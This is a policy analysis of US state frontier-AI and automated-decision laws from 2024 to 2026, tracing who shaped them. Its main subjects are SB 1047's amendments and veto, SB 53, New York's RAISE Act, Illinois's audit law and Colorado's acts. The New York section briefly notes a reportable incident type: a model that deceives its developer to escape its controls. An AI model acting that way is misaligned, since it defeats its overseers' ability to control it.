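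Neither Engine nor Andreessen Horowitz mentioned the clause in its August letter, although both wrote at length about the interests of start-ups. Calvin says that some start-ups and larger companies had warned of unintended consequences. A ban on discounts could, for instance, have stopped cloud providers from giving start-ups free computing credits to attract them as customers. This worry seems reasonable, because the clause had an exception for academic and noncommercial users but none for start-ups. Wiener could have added one, but he removed the clause instead.

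Employees of AI companies also had a stake in the bill. In June the committee prompted stronger whistleblower protections, soon after current and former staff of OpenAI and Google published a letter asking for the right to warn about dangers. Opponents said little about these protections in public. The protections survived, though Wiener eased the duties of contractors.

### What Anthropic asked for

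Many of the August changes follow a letter that Anthropic (2024) sent on 23 July to the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee. Anthropic did not support the bill as it stood but promised to do so if the legislature made all the changes it proposed. It mainly asked the legislature to give up most enforcement before harm occurs. It argued that AI safety was too young a science for the state to prescribe what a good protocol contains. Anthropic had spent months on its own protocol and still found many ambiguities when it first applied the protocol to a product. It preferred that companies write their own protocols, publish them and face liability if a poor one contributed to a catastrophe. The table compares some of its requests with the final bill.

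| Anthropic's request in July | Final bill |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished, but an existing agency can issue guidance and binding rules for auditors |
| Limit enforcement before harm to missing or misrepresented protocols and imminent catastrophic risks | Fines mainly after harm or an imminent threat; the attorney general can still seek court orders earlier |
| Judge "reasonable care" partly by the quality of the protocol | Adopted |
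| Publish protocols instead of filing them with a regulator | Adopted, with full copies for the attorney general on request |
| Count fine-tuning only above $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever is greater | Above $10 million and 3 × 10^25 operations |
| Remove perjury | Adopted |
| Remove uniform pricing | Adopted |
| Remove identity checks on customers of large computing clusters | Refused |
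| Allow 15 days to report an incident | Refused; 72 hours stayed |

In a second letter, to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) called the new text "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". Anthropic now thought the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but was not certain.

The $10 million floor shows how hard it is to tell whom an amendment was made for. Calvin listed it under the heading "Open-source", and Andreessen Horowitz had complained that the bill covered fine-tuning regardless of cost. But the figure was in Anthropic's letter, and Anthropic does not publish its models' weights. Anthropic said it wanted to keep the duties on larger companies with more resources, which start-ups also wanted. Pressure from critics such as Andreessen Horowitz and Anthropic's letter probably both led to the floor, and the amount probably came from Anthropic.

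Two other changes can be credited more clearly to people who build on open models. The limit on the shutdown duty addressed a complaint that open-source developers had made for months, including at a town hall with Wiener at GitHub, and Wiener made his promise soon after hearing from them. Meta and the Chamber of Commerce wanted the same limit, so open-source developers were not the only influence. The rule that counts only a person's own fine-tuning is better evidence of downstream influence, because it was of little use to large laboratories, which know how much training their own models have had. However, it affected almost nobody because the threshold was 3 × 10^25 operations.

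### Which changes weakened safety

The changes for open-source users reduced safety only slightly. They exempted people who had no control over the risk, such as a developer who could not reach other people's copies of a model. The bill kept its main protection against dangerous open models, the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

The limit on fines was a bigger loss. Before August, the bill would have let the state fine a developer for skipping its safety tests. Afterwards, a developer that skipped them without causing harm would face no fine, and the attorney general could get a court order only by showing a threat of irreparable injury. Anthropic's argument for waiting until harm occurs is reasonable for ordinary accidents, where companies learn from small failures, but weaker for the harms this bill was about. A fine of $10 million is small next to $500 million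 of damage or a mass-casualty attack. Victims could be awarded far more in damages, but the company may not have the money to pay them. The change did nothing for start-ups below the thresholds, which could not have been fined anyway.

The final version of the bill, amended in August, also dropped the Frontier Model Division. In the June version, the division would have reviewed every developer's certificate each year, advised the attorney general on violations and published anonymized incident reports. In the final version, certificates and incident reports went straight to the attorney general, whose office became the only one enforcing the developers' duties. In May, Ari Kagan, a consultant who worked with Wiener, had reassured founders that this office had very limited capacity and would look only at extraordinarily important cases. Start-up founders had attacked the division, and Anthropic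 also wanted it removed, writing that it might end up harming "the startup ecosystem or independent developers".

The changes to audits both strengthened and weakened the bill. The June text required a certificate from an accredited auditor before any release, but only from 2028. The final text required yearly audits from 2026 but let developers ignore the auditor's recommendations. Dropping the penalty of perjury and changing the standard to reasonable care were smaller losses, since lying to a public agency was already illegal and the old standard was too unclear to enforce with confidence.

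A few amendments made the bill stricter. In June the committee abolished the exemption for models that developers certified as harmless. The Chamber of Commerce had complained that the exemption was impossible to use, because developers had to apply before training the model they were supposed to assess. The committee agreed, but responded by making every covered model subject to the duties. In August Wiener added the duty to publish protocols and narrowed the exception for public information. Expert knowledge assembled from obscure virology papers, for example, would no longer count as information anybody could have found.

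The concessions did not win over the groups that spoke for small firms. On 7 August Zoe Lofgren of California, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, had written to Wiener with concerns that included small firms' reliance on open models from large ones (House Science Committee Democrats (2024)). On 19 August she and other members of Congress wrote to the Assembly's speaker, acknowledging the amendments but still objecting to the bill (House Science Committee Democrats (2024)). The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August and the Senate agreed the next day. On 12 September the National Venture Capital Association asked Newsom to veto the bill on behalf of hundreds of investment firms and the companies they fund (NVCA (2024)).

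## The veto of SB 1047 and the frontier AI laws that followed, 2024 to 2026

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, seventeen days after the venture capital association asked him to. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a weaker law on the same subject, and by July 2026 New York and Illinois had enacted laws modelled on it. Only California's is in force so far. None of the three laws imposes duties on a firm that only builds on somebody else's model.

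### The governor's reasons

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill covered models according to the cost and amount of computation used to train them. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored how people use a model, so it would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wanted rules based on evidence about where AI capabilities were heading.

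Newsom did not mention start-ups or open-source developers in his veto message. He came closest in a clause about curtailing innovation and in noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Start-up founders had spent the summer asking for a bill that covered fewer companies, but Newsom's arguments, if acted on, would have worried small firms. A law that reached small, specialized models would cover companies that SB 1047 spared, and one based on high-risk uses would put duties on the firms that deploy AI, as the EU's does.

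Senator Wiener replied the same day, in his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, that he would have welcomed this input while the legislature could still change the bill. He had an obvious interest in making Newsom's reasons look like afterthoughts, but SB 53 gives his complaint some support. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 training operations that Newsom had criticized and also does not account for how people use a model, so the threshold was probably not what changed Newsom's mind between the two bills.

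### Who might have persuaded him

More than 150 organizations and individuals opposed the bill, outnumbering its supporters by more than three to one, according to Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*. San Francisco Mayor London Breed was among the opponents. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute, which backed the bill, told Pluribus News that venture capitalists had mobilized a network of AI companies, making opposition look larger than it was among the public.

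No public document connects any of these people to the decision. Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress predicted the veto because he thought Newsom saw the technology industry as "a crown jewel of California's economy". This was a lobbyist's explanation, but it fits the governor's reminder about the 32 companies. A governor who fears that companies will leave can act on that fear without being lobbied, which makes this kind of influence very hard to trace.

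The members of Congress who wrote against the bill had even less influence. Some opponents had argued that California was intruding on the federal government's responsibility for national security. Newsom rejected that argument and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted".

Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford professor who had called SB 1047 "troubling", is the most plausible link between downstream users and the veto. *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), released by Governor Gavin Newsom's office on the day of the veto, named her to help lead an expert group on what should replace the bill. Her co-leaders were Tino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. Li had spoken for academic researchers who depend on open models, so a downstream argument may have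 reached Newsom through her. Her appointment shows that he trusted her, but not that she had asked for a veto.

Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, think the bill's early drafts did it lasting damage. Those drafts included perjury penalties and unfamiliar wording that might have affected open models, which is partly why the bill attracted so much anger. If they are right, the founders who protested in the spring contributed to the veto by helping to give the bill a reputation that it no longer deserved by the end of August.

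### What SB 53 requires

The expert group published its final report in June 2025 (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025). In the opening findings of SB 53, the legislature credits the group with "sound principles" and endorses public reporting, whistleblower protection and incident reports. When Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, his office described it as building on the report (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025). Wiener was again the bill's author. Two of SB 1047's sponsors, Economic Security California Action and Encode, sponsored SB 53 with the Secure AI Project, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

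The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 53* reproduces, calls anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations a frontier developer. A "large frontier developer" also had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. Every frontier developer must:

- publish a short report with each new model, covering matters such as its intended uses and any restrictions on them
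- report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk

The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces such risks. It must summarize its assessment of each new model and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from large developers.

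In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi described most of the vetoed bill's safeguards as requirements to have a policy, disclose it and follow it. SB 53 keeps those requirements and removes most of the rest of the bill.

SB 53 was stronger until late summer 2025. A version analysed by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection would have required outside audits from 2030. In the final weeks, legislators dropped the audits, reduced the fines, relaxed incident reporting and narrowed the whistleblower protections, according to the San Francisco Public Press. One change made the law stricter by lowering the threshold for a catastrophe, which the committee's version had set at more than 100 deaths or serious injuries.

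The newspaper tried to find out who had asked for these changes. Wiener did not answer its records request, and legislative officials withheld the documents. Technology lobbyists had told Wiener that they disliked early versions. Anthropic, the only major AI company that publicly supported the bill, spent $200,000 lobbying on it.

In July 2024 Anthropic asked for 15 days to report an incident, and Wiener refused. SB 53 allows 15 days. Anthropic also wanted companies to write and publish their own protocols, and wanted the state to drop identity checks on customers of large computing clusters. SB 53 matches those requests too. This resemblance does not prove that Anthropic wrote any of the law, and other companies also wanted lighter duties. The law omits Anthropic's 2024 proposal that a company should face liability if a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe.

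### How the thresholds leave downstream users out

This table places the insurance start-up, which fine-tunes somebody else's open model, beside three other invented companies.

| Company | Operations it used itself | Annual revenue | Position under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance start-up | 4.2 × 10^18 | $3 million | No duties |
| Supermarket chain that fine-tunes a model for its shops | 10^20 | $10 billion | No duties |
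| New laboratory living on investors' money | 2 × 10^26 | $40 million | Short reports and incident reports, but no fines |
| Established laboratory | 2 × 10^26 | $5 billion | All duties and fines |

California's law also counts the computation that went into the original model toward a fine-tuned model's total, so the start-up's adapted copy of a very large model could itself count as a frontier model. But the law makes someone a frontier developer only if they have used, or intend to use, the amount of computing power that defines a frontier model themselves. The start-up is therefore not a frontier developer, even if its supplier is. Illinois has a shorter definition of a frontier developer, which a court would probably read the same way.

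The compute threshold alone excludes practically every downstream user, including the supermarket chain. The revenue threshold matters only to companies that have already spent heavily on training a frontier model, so it mostly helps laboratories like the third one in the table. The San Francisco Public Press pointed out that a test based on training costs or venture capital might cover more companies. Revenue is some indication of who can afford lawyers and compliance staff, but a laboratory with little revenue and billions from investors can afford them too, and its model may be just as dangerous.

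In its findings, the California legislature said it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It acknowledged that such companies' models may one day pose a catastrophic risk and that another law may then be needed. Newsom had identified the same weakness in SB 1047, and the legislature did not fix it. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, taking account of views from industry and the open-source community, among others. SB 1047 would have gone further by giving the open-source community one of nine seats on a board that had to approve changes to the thresholds.

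Start-ups and researchers kept one benefit from the vetoed bill. SB 53 calls for a plan for CalCompute, the public computing cluster, but only if the legislature funds it.

### New York changes its law after passing it

New York's legislature passed the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (RAISE Act) in June 2025. It was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the Act banned the release of models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It also covered models made by knowledge distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's output, if the computing cost exceeded $5 million. Distillation can reproduce many of a large model's abilities with far less computation, so a threshold based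 only on training compute can miss distilled models.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, on the condition that legislators change it. She objected in her memorandum that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). New York's governors may negotiate such changes privately before signing a bill. The resulting amendment repealed and replaced the June text, according to the New York State Senate's copy. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

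The San Francisco Public Press estimated that the provisions taken from SB 53 are about 95% identical to California's wording. The amendment removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and limited the law's main duties to companies with revenue above $500 million. It also cut the maximum fines from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

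New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, but the amendment narrowed what counts as one. Under the June text, if thieves copied the weights of a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, the developer would have had to report the theft even if no one was hurt. Under the new text, which the New York State Senate also published, the developer must report the theft only if it results in death or bodily injury. One of the four kinds of incident still requires no injury. A developer must report a model that deceives it to escape its controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

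Some parts of the agreement were sensible or strengthened the law. A developer reporting an incident with a model that an unrelated company has modified may explain the limits of what it knows, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). This helps developers of open models without excusing them from reporting. The amended law also gives New York's Department of Financial Services broad power to write and enforce rules, which no California agency has under SB 53.

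Andrew Gounardes, the bill's sponsor in the state senate, told the San Francisco Public Press that he had accepted weaker terms because "we felt a lot of pressure from the VC community" during the negotiations. Andreessen Horowitz and industry groups publicly attacked the bill. Gounardes mocked the warnings in advertisements and text messages, describing them as claims that the bill would destroy rainbows and leave children without ice cream. The American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz supports, spent more than $100,000 on digital advertisements and told New Yorkers that the bill would destroy jobs and stifle innovation.

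The investors also spent money on campaigns. Leading the Future, a political committee with more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others, donated to Hochul's re-election campaign. It also tried to defeat Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the state assembly, in his run for Congress. Ron Conway, another of its backers, helped Hochul raise money in San Francisco, as did Julie Samuels of the industry group Tech:NYC. Bores also raised money for Hochul, at a dinner with AI experts and software engineers that brought in nearly $250,000.

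None of this shows what Hochul was thinking, though Gounardes said that her office insisted on following California and that the bill's supporters could not change its position. A governor may want her state's law to match California's even if she received no donations, especially while Washington is threatening to override state laws. Gounardes also has a reason to blame investors for the compromise, since he agreed to it. But his account fits the sequence of events well, and legislators had little other reason to retreat. Of the 79 letters they received about the bill, 73 supported it, including some from start-ups and venture capital firms.

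### Illinois brings back the audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026. It uses California's thresholds and definition of a critical safety incident, but requires incident reports within 72 hours. It is the first state law to require an outside audit of AI laboratories' safety practices. From 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an auditor every year. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The developer has 30 days to publish the report, with sensitive parts redacted. The developer also pays a share of the cost of administering the law.

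The auditor checks whether a company has published what the law requires and followed its own framework. A company with an undemanding framework could therefore pass. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and individuals cannot sue under the Act. Most provisions take effect on 1 January 2027, a year before the audits begin, according to Wilson Sonsini.

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, the Daily Herald reported. Illinois lawmakers estimated that the three states account for roughly 40% of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026). Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, thinks the three laws look intentionally coordinated. Another Illinois bill, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), introduced in February, would instead have freed a developer from liability for critical harms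 it had not caused intentionally or recklessly, if it published a safety protocol and a transparency report.

### SB 1047 beside its successors

The table compares the final text of SB 1047 with the three laws in their current form.

| Duty | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Assess every covered model; keep records that let outsiders repeat the tests | Follow own framework; publish a summary of results | As in California | As in California; framework from 2028 |
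| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No ban | Ban removed in 2026 | No ban |
| Shutdown | Must be able to shut down models it controls | None | None | None |
| Outside audit | Yearly from 2026 | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Incident reports | 72 hours, including thefts of weights that raise the risk of critical harm | 15 days; thefts only if someone is hurt | 72 hours; thefts only if someone is hurt | 72 hours; thefts only if someone is hurt |
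| Fines | Up to 10% of training compute cost, then 30%, after harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Damages | Attorney general could seek them | Not in the law | Not in the law | Not in the law |

The frontier AI laws that followed SB 1047 all dropped its shutdown duty, its ban on dangerous releases, and its general duty to take reasonable care against critical harm. The only trace of the duty of care in California and New York is a finding that collective safety depends in part on developers "taking due care". Kohler and Klaus point out that ordinary negligence law already required such care before SB 1047, and the new laws leave that law in place. Victims can therefore still sue, but a state can't use the new laws to keep a dangerous model off the market.

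The new laws are tougher in one respect. Unlike SB 1047's final text, California's law allows fines before any harm occurs, such as when a large developer ignores its own framework. But a $1 million fine is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company that can be fined, and a far smaller share for the leading laboratories.

### Better aim or cover

If complaints from downstream users had led legislators to target their rules better, the changes since August 2024 should mostly concern duties that affected those users, directly or through their suppliers. The shutdown duty no longer affected them, because Wiener had already limited it to models under the developer's control. Dropping the audits saved money for a few very large companies. Narrowing the definition of an incident did not help the insurance start-up, which has good reason to want to know if somebody has stolen its supplier's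 model.

The release ban is where legislators had the best case for a narrower change. Engine had warned that steep penalties could discourage companies from publishing the models that start-ups use, and removing the ban left fewer violations to penalize. But legislators also removed it for closed models, which their makers can still withdraw or fix after release. Exempting only open models would have addressed Engine's concern, though it would have lifted the ban where mistakes are hardest to undo.

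New York provides the best evidence that small firms served as cover for large ones. A group backed by a venture capital firm warned the public about lost jobs, and the amendment then cut fines for companies with revenue above $500 million. The start-ups that wrote to legislators in favour of the bill gained nothing from that cut. Still, the governors made little use of small firms in explaining their decisions. Newsom did not mention them in his veto, and Hochul said she objected to vague drafting. Talk of start-ups probably did more to build opposition than to justify the final decisions.

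What the large developers would accept explains the surviving duties better than either reading does. The California legislature wrote in SB 53 that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, so the law mostly makes an existing practice compulsory and enforceable. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which required yearly audits, but two years later supported an Illinois bill that also required them. Unlike SB 1047, the Illinois bill did not ban dangerous releases or require developers to build in a shutdown. Downstream users won narrower clauses in the summer of 2024, while Wiener was amending SB 1047 and still hoped to pass it, but the later bargaining over audits, fines and incident reports was mainly between legislators, governors and the companies that train the models.

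## Businesses that use AI and the laws on automated decisions, 2024 to 2026

Frontier AI laws exclude nearly all businesses that use a model somebody else trained. Laws on automated decisions apply directly to organizations that use software to help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical treatment, whatever model the software runs on. They aim to prevent unfair treatment of individuals, especially discrimination. A furniture shop that uses AI to shortlist applicants for warehouse jobs can therefore have more duties under such a law than the lab that trained the model.

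Most of these laws and bills combine some of the same four duties. The first is to do an impact assessment, a written study of whom a system might treat unfairly and what the organization does to prevent it. The second is to give people notice that software will play a part in a decision about them. The third is to give an explanation to anyone the organization turns down, and the fourth is to let them appeal to a human reviewer.

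The assessment usually takes the most work, and a small firm is poorly placed to do it well. Suppose 2,000 shops use the same hiring software, and ten men and ten women apply to each. The software shortlists 30% of the men and 20% of the women. Each shop sees three men and two women on its list, which could easily be chance. But across all the shops, 2,000 fewer women are shortlisted than if the software had selected them at the same rate as men. Only the software's maker, or someone else who can pool the data, would notice. This is a good argument for requiring the maker to do the testing, but it doesn't justify dropping the test.

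### California tries first

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democrat in the California State Assembly, proposed a law on automated decisions in 2023, but it failed amid broad industry opposition. She introduced another bill, AB 2930, in February 2024. *California to consider regulating AI algorithm bias again* (He, 2024) reports that the bill would have required companies to assess an AI tool before releasing it and to hold it back if it produced discriminatory results. The penalty for using a discriminatory system would have been $25,000 per violation.

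Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI lobbied against the bill, and so did companies that mainly use AI. According to a KQED article, nearly 100 companies in many industries opposed it, including the health insurer Blue Shield of California, the drug companies Genentech and Pfizer, and the dating app company Bumble. None of these four is a small business. Blue Shield had an obvious interest, since the bill covered insurance decisions. The others may have cared more about hiring, which every company does. The bill also had some support within the industry, where, according to He, a couple of participants were working to advance it.

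In August the Senate Appropriations Committee narrowed the bill to employment, where two state agencies were already drafting rules. Bauer-Kahan then dropped it, and it went to the inactive file about 15 minutes before the session ended on 31 August, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Anti-Discrimination Job Bill Dropped by California Lawmakers* (2024). By then her efforts had helped inspire a law in Colorado.

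### Colorado's 2024 act and its exemption for small deployers

Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) in May 2024, despite expressing reservations. The act covered AI systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, decisions about education, jobs, lending, housing, insurance, health care, legal services and essential government services. A deployer of such a system had to:

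- use reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable discrimination
- run a risk-management programme
- complete an impact assessment every year, and again within 90 days of a substantial change to the system
- tell people about the system before it affected a decision
- give anyone it turned down the main reasons, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal to a human where technically feasible
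- report any discrimination it discovered to the state's attorney general within 90 days

Developers also had to use reasonable care and tell deployers how they had tested the system for discrimination. Only the attorney general could enforce the act.

A deployer with fewer than 50 full-time employees could skip the risk programme, the impact assessment and the public statement on its website, but it still owed people reasonable care, notice, an explanation and an appeal. To qualify, it had to keep to the uses the developer had disclosed and could not train the system on the deployer's own data. Any further learning by the system had to come from other data. The deployer also had to make any impact assessment the developer had supplied available to consumers.

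These conditions quite closely track how much control a business has over the software. A furniture shop with 30 staff that buys hiring software and uses it as sold would qualify for the exemption. It would lose the exemption if it trained the software on records of its own past hires, which is one of the easiest ways to build old prejudices into a new system. It would also lose the exemption when it hired a fiftieth employee, because the conditions applied for as long as the shop used the software.

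However, a small deployer could qualify for the exemption even if nobody had done an assessment. It had to pass on any assessment it received, but the act let developers supply their information in other forms, such as a model card.

Start-ups had a stronger complaint than small shops because the act had no exemption for small developers. A five-person company that sold hiring software counted as a developer and had to document its tests, publish a statement about its systems and report discrimination risks to the attorney general, as a large vendor would.

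### From delay to repeal

A month after Polis signed the act, he, Attorney General Phil Weiser and its sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, promised to revise it. One aim was to focus it on developers instead of smaller companies that deploy AI. Legislators failed to agree on amendments in their regular 2025 session. Polis called a special session partly to try again, but they only postponed the act from 1 February to 30 June 2026.

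Pressure then came from much larger parties. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop the act, arguing that its rules on discrimination violated the US Constitution, and the Justice Department moved to join the case. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that Weiser had confirmed he would not enforce the act that summer.

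On 14 May Polis signed the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which replaced the act before it had taken effect. Rodriguez sponsored this bill too. *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, explains that the bill followed the recommendations of a bipartisan committee. EU negotiators agreed to delay the EU's own high-risk rules only a week before Polis signed, so their agreement at most confirmed what Colorado had already decided, although Goodwin lists it among the signs of concern that led to the committee.

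| Clause | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Those that assist a decision and could alter it | Those that affect the outcome and are more than a trivial factor |
| Reasonable care against discrimination | Developers and deployers | Removed |
| Risk programme and yearly impact assessment | Deployers, except small ones that qualify | Removed |
| Reporting discrimination to the attorney general | Developers and deployers, within 90 days | Removed |
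| Developer's information for deployers | Includes how it tested for discrimination and what it did about it | Intended uses, known limits, types of training data and instructions |
| Notice before a decision | Directly to each person where possible | A prominent public notice or link is enough |
| Explanation after a refusal | Main reasons and the system's contribution | What was decided and the system's role, within 30 days; more on request |
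| Correcting data | Incorrect personal data | Factual errors, but not opinions, predictions or scores |
| Appeal | Human review if technically feasible | Human review if commercially reasonable, by a trained person who can change the decision |
| Violations | A defence for firms that find and fix their own | Usually 60 days to fix them after a notice, until 2030 |
| Small deployers | Exempt from three duties | No exemption |
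| Start | 1 February 2026, later 30 June 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

Small deployers lost their exemption, but the duties it covered no longer apply to anyone. The 30-person furniture shop, which would probably never have had to write an impact assessment, now has a simpler notice to give, and the act no longer requires it to use reasonable care against discrimination. An employer with 5,000 staff benefits far more. Vendors of decision software also benefit, including the start-ups that had no exemption in 2024. The new test for appeals may still favour small firms, because a review that is commercially reasonable for a bank may not be for a shop.

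Some large users got further relief. Hospitals and other organizations covered by federal health privacy law are exempt from most of the act except when they make employment decisions, though they must give patients a general notice. A hospital that uses software to decide whom to treat first therefore has fewer duties than a shop that uses it to choose warehouse staff. The privacy group EPIC complained in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that many of the industries most likely to use such technology were exempt.

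The legislature removed deployers' duty to test the software and stopped requiring its makers to tell deployers about the tests the makers run. This differs from what Polis and Rodriguez had promised in 2024. They could have moved the testing to the makers, who can see patterns that no single deployer can.

### Who pays when the software discriminates

Deployers and their suppliers can both gain from having fewer duties, but they disagree about who should be liable when something goes wrong. A shop that uses hiring software cannot see how the software ranks applicants, and the vendor cannot see whether the shop gives the software bad data or ignores its warnings. Either can plausibly blame the other, and the one with more bargaining power can decide in advance, by contract, who is liable. For example, a vendor's standard terms may include an indemnity, a promise by the customer to repay whatever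 the vendor loses in a lawsuit.

Colorado's 2026 act requires courts to divide fault for discrimination between an AI vendor and the business using its system, and it voids any contract clause that shifts the cost of a party's own discrimination. Suppose a rejected applicant wins $100,000 from a shop and its vendor, and a court finds the vendor 70% at fault and the shop 30%. The shop would pay $30,000 under the act, but the whole sum if it had to indemnify the vendor. SB 1047 contained a similar rule for the largest models. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) thought the change called for an immediate review of contracts with AI vendors. The rule is probably the most useful part of the act for small deployers, and it does not reduce applicants' protection.

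The vendor can still avoid liability if the shop used the software in a way the vendor had not intended, advertised or agreed to. Vendors therefore have a reason to describe their products narrowly. The act also does not cover a general chatbot if nobody markets or intends it for important decisions about people and its acceptable-use policy prohibits such use. A shop manager who pastes 40 CVs into one and asks for the best five probably still has a deployer's duties, because she intends to use it for hiring, but she will have no supplier to share liability or provide the documentation.

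Open-source developers cannot rely on that exclusion, because an open-source licence cannot forbid particular uses. The act protects them instead by limiting a developer's disclosure duties to systems the developer marketed, configured or licensed for such decisions.

Dividing fault between the shop and the vendor may leave applicants with less money if either business cannot pay. The act does not make the shop responsible for the vendor's share unless existing law already does, so if the vendor goes bankrupt, the applicant may collect only $30,000.

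### AB 1018 copies Colorado and still fails

Bauer-Kahan returned in 2025 with AB 1018. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 1018* (2025) lists two sponsors, the California branch of the Service Employees International Union and TechEquity Action, which campaigns on technology and economic fairness. The bill would have required developers to evaluate their systems' performance and deployers to submit them to outside audits. It would also have let people appeal decisions and, in an early version, opt out of automated ones. EPIC's *Strong Bill Protecting Consumers from Harms of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) reported that a coalition of 48 organizations supported it. The Assembly passed it 50 to 16 in June.

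In September Bauer-Kahan postponed the bill to the next year. According to CalMatters (2025), a California news site, she wanted more time to talk to Governor Newsom and more than 70 opponents. Not all of the opponents were businesses, since courts and hospitals are deployers too. The state's Judicial Council, which sets policy for the courts, shared the bill's aim but opposed it unless it was amended, according to the council's *Senate Floor Alert* (2025).

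Bauer-Kahan revived the bill in August 2026 without the impact assessments and audits. The final text, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1018* (2026), defines an "adverse outcome" in almost the same words as Colorado's new law. Most of a deployer's duties now applied only after such an outcome, and the deadline for some notices rose from five days to 30, as in Colorado. Bauer-Kahan's earlier bills had helped inspire Colorado's first law, and she now followed Colorado in weakening the requirements.

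OCBC (2026), which represents businesses in Orange County, called the amendments to Bauer-Kahan's bill "meaningful improvements" but kept opposing the bill. It argued that the risk of being sued could discourage small and midsize firms from adopting AI, though it did not estimate what the bill would cost them. It also complained about a patchwork of state laws, just after Bauer-Kahan had made her bill more like Colorado's. The Senate had not passed the bill when the session ended, and the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* lists it as dead.

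California did pass a narrower law that year. The No Robo Bosses Act (SB 947) prohibits employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. If they rely mainly on one, a person must corroborate the result and the worker must receive a notice, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). Newsom signed it along with a law on workplace surveillance. *Reflecting on Digital Rights Wins and Losses in Sacramento* (Alajaji, 2026) credits labour groups with championing these protections.

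SB 947 probably passed partly because it covered only employers. AB 1018 also covered decisions by insurers, lenders, landlords and, until the last weeks, most hospitals. Each of these industries has its own association in Sacramento. Covering another sector protects more people but also adds an organized opponent.

Connecticut's new law, the CART Act, is more modest on employment. Since October 2026, employers giving official notice of mass layoffs have had to say whether AI played a part in them, according to Mills (2026) in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*. Federal law generally requires such notices only from employers with at least 100 workers, so the requirement affects few small firms.

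### Small firms and the people they turn down

Advocates for consumers, workers and civil rights have a strong argument against exemptions based on size. A letting agency with ten employees can keep a family out of a home just as one with 10,000 can, and a family that needs a home next month may not be able to look for a landlord that doesn't use AI. Colorado's 2024 act partly reflected this argument by excusing small deployers from paperwork but not from their duties to the people they assessed.

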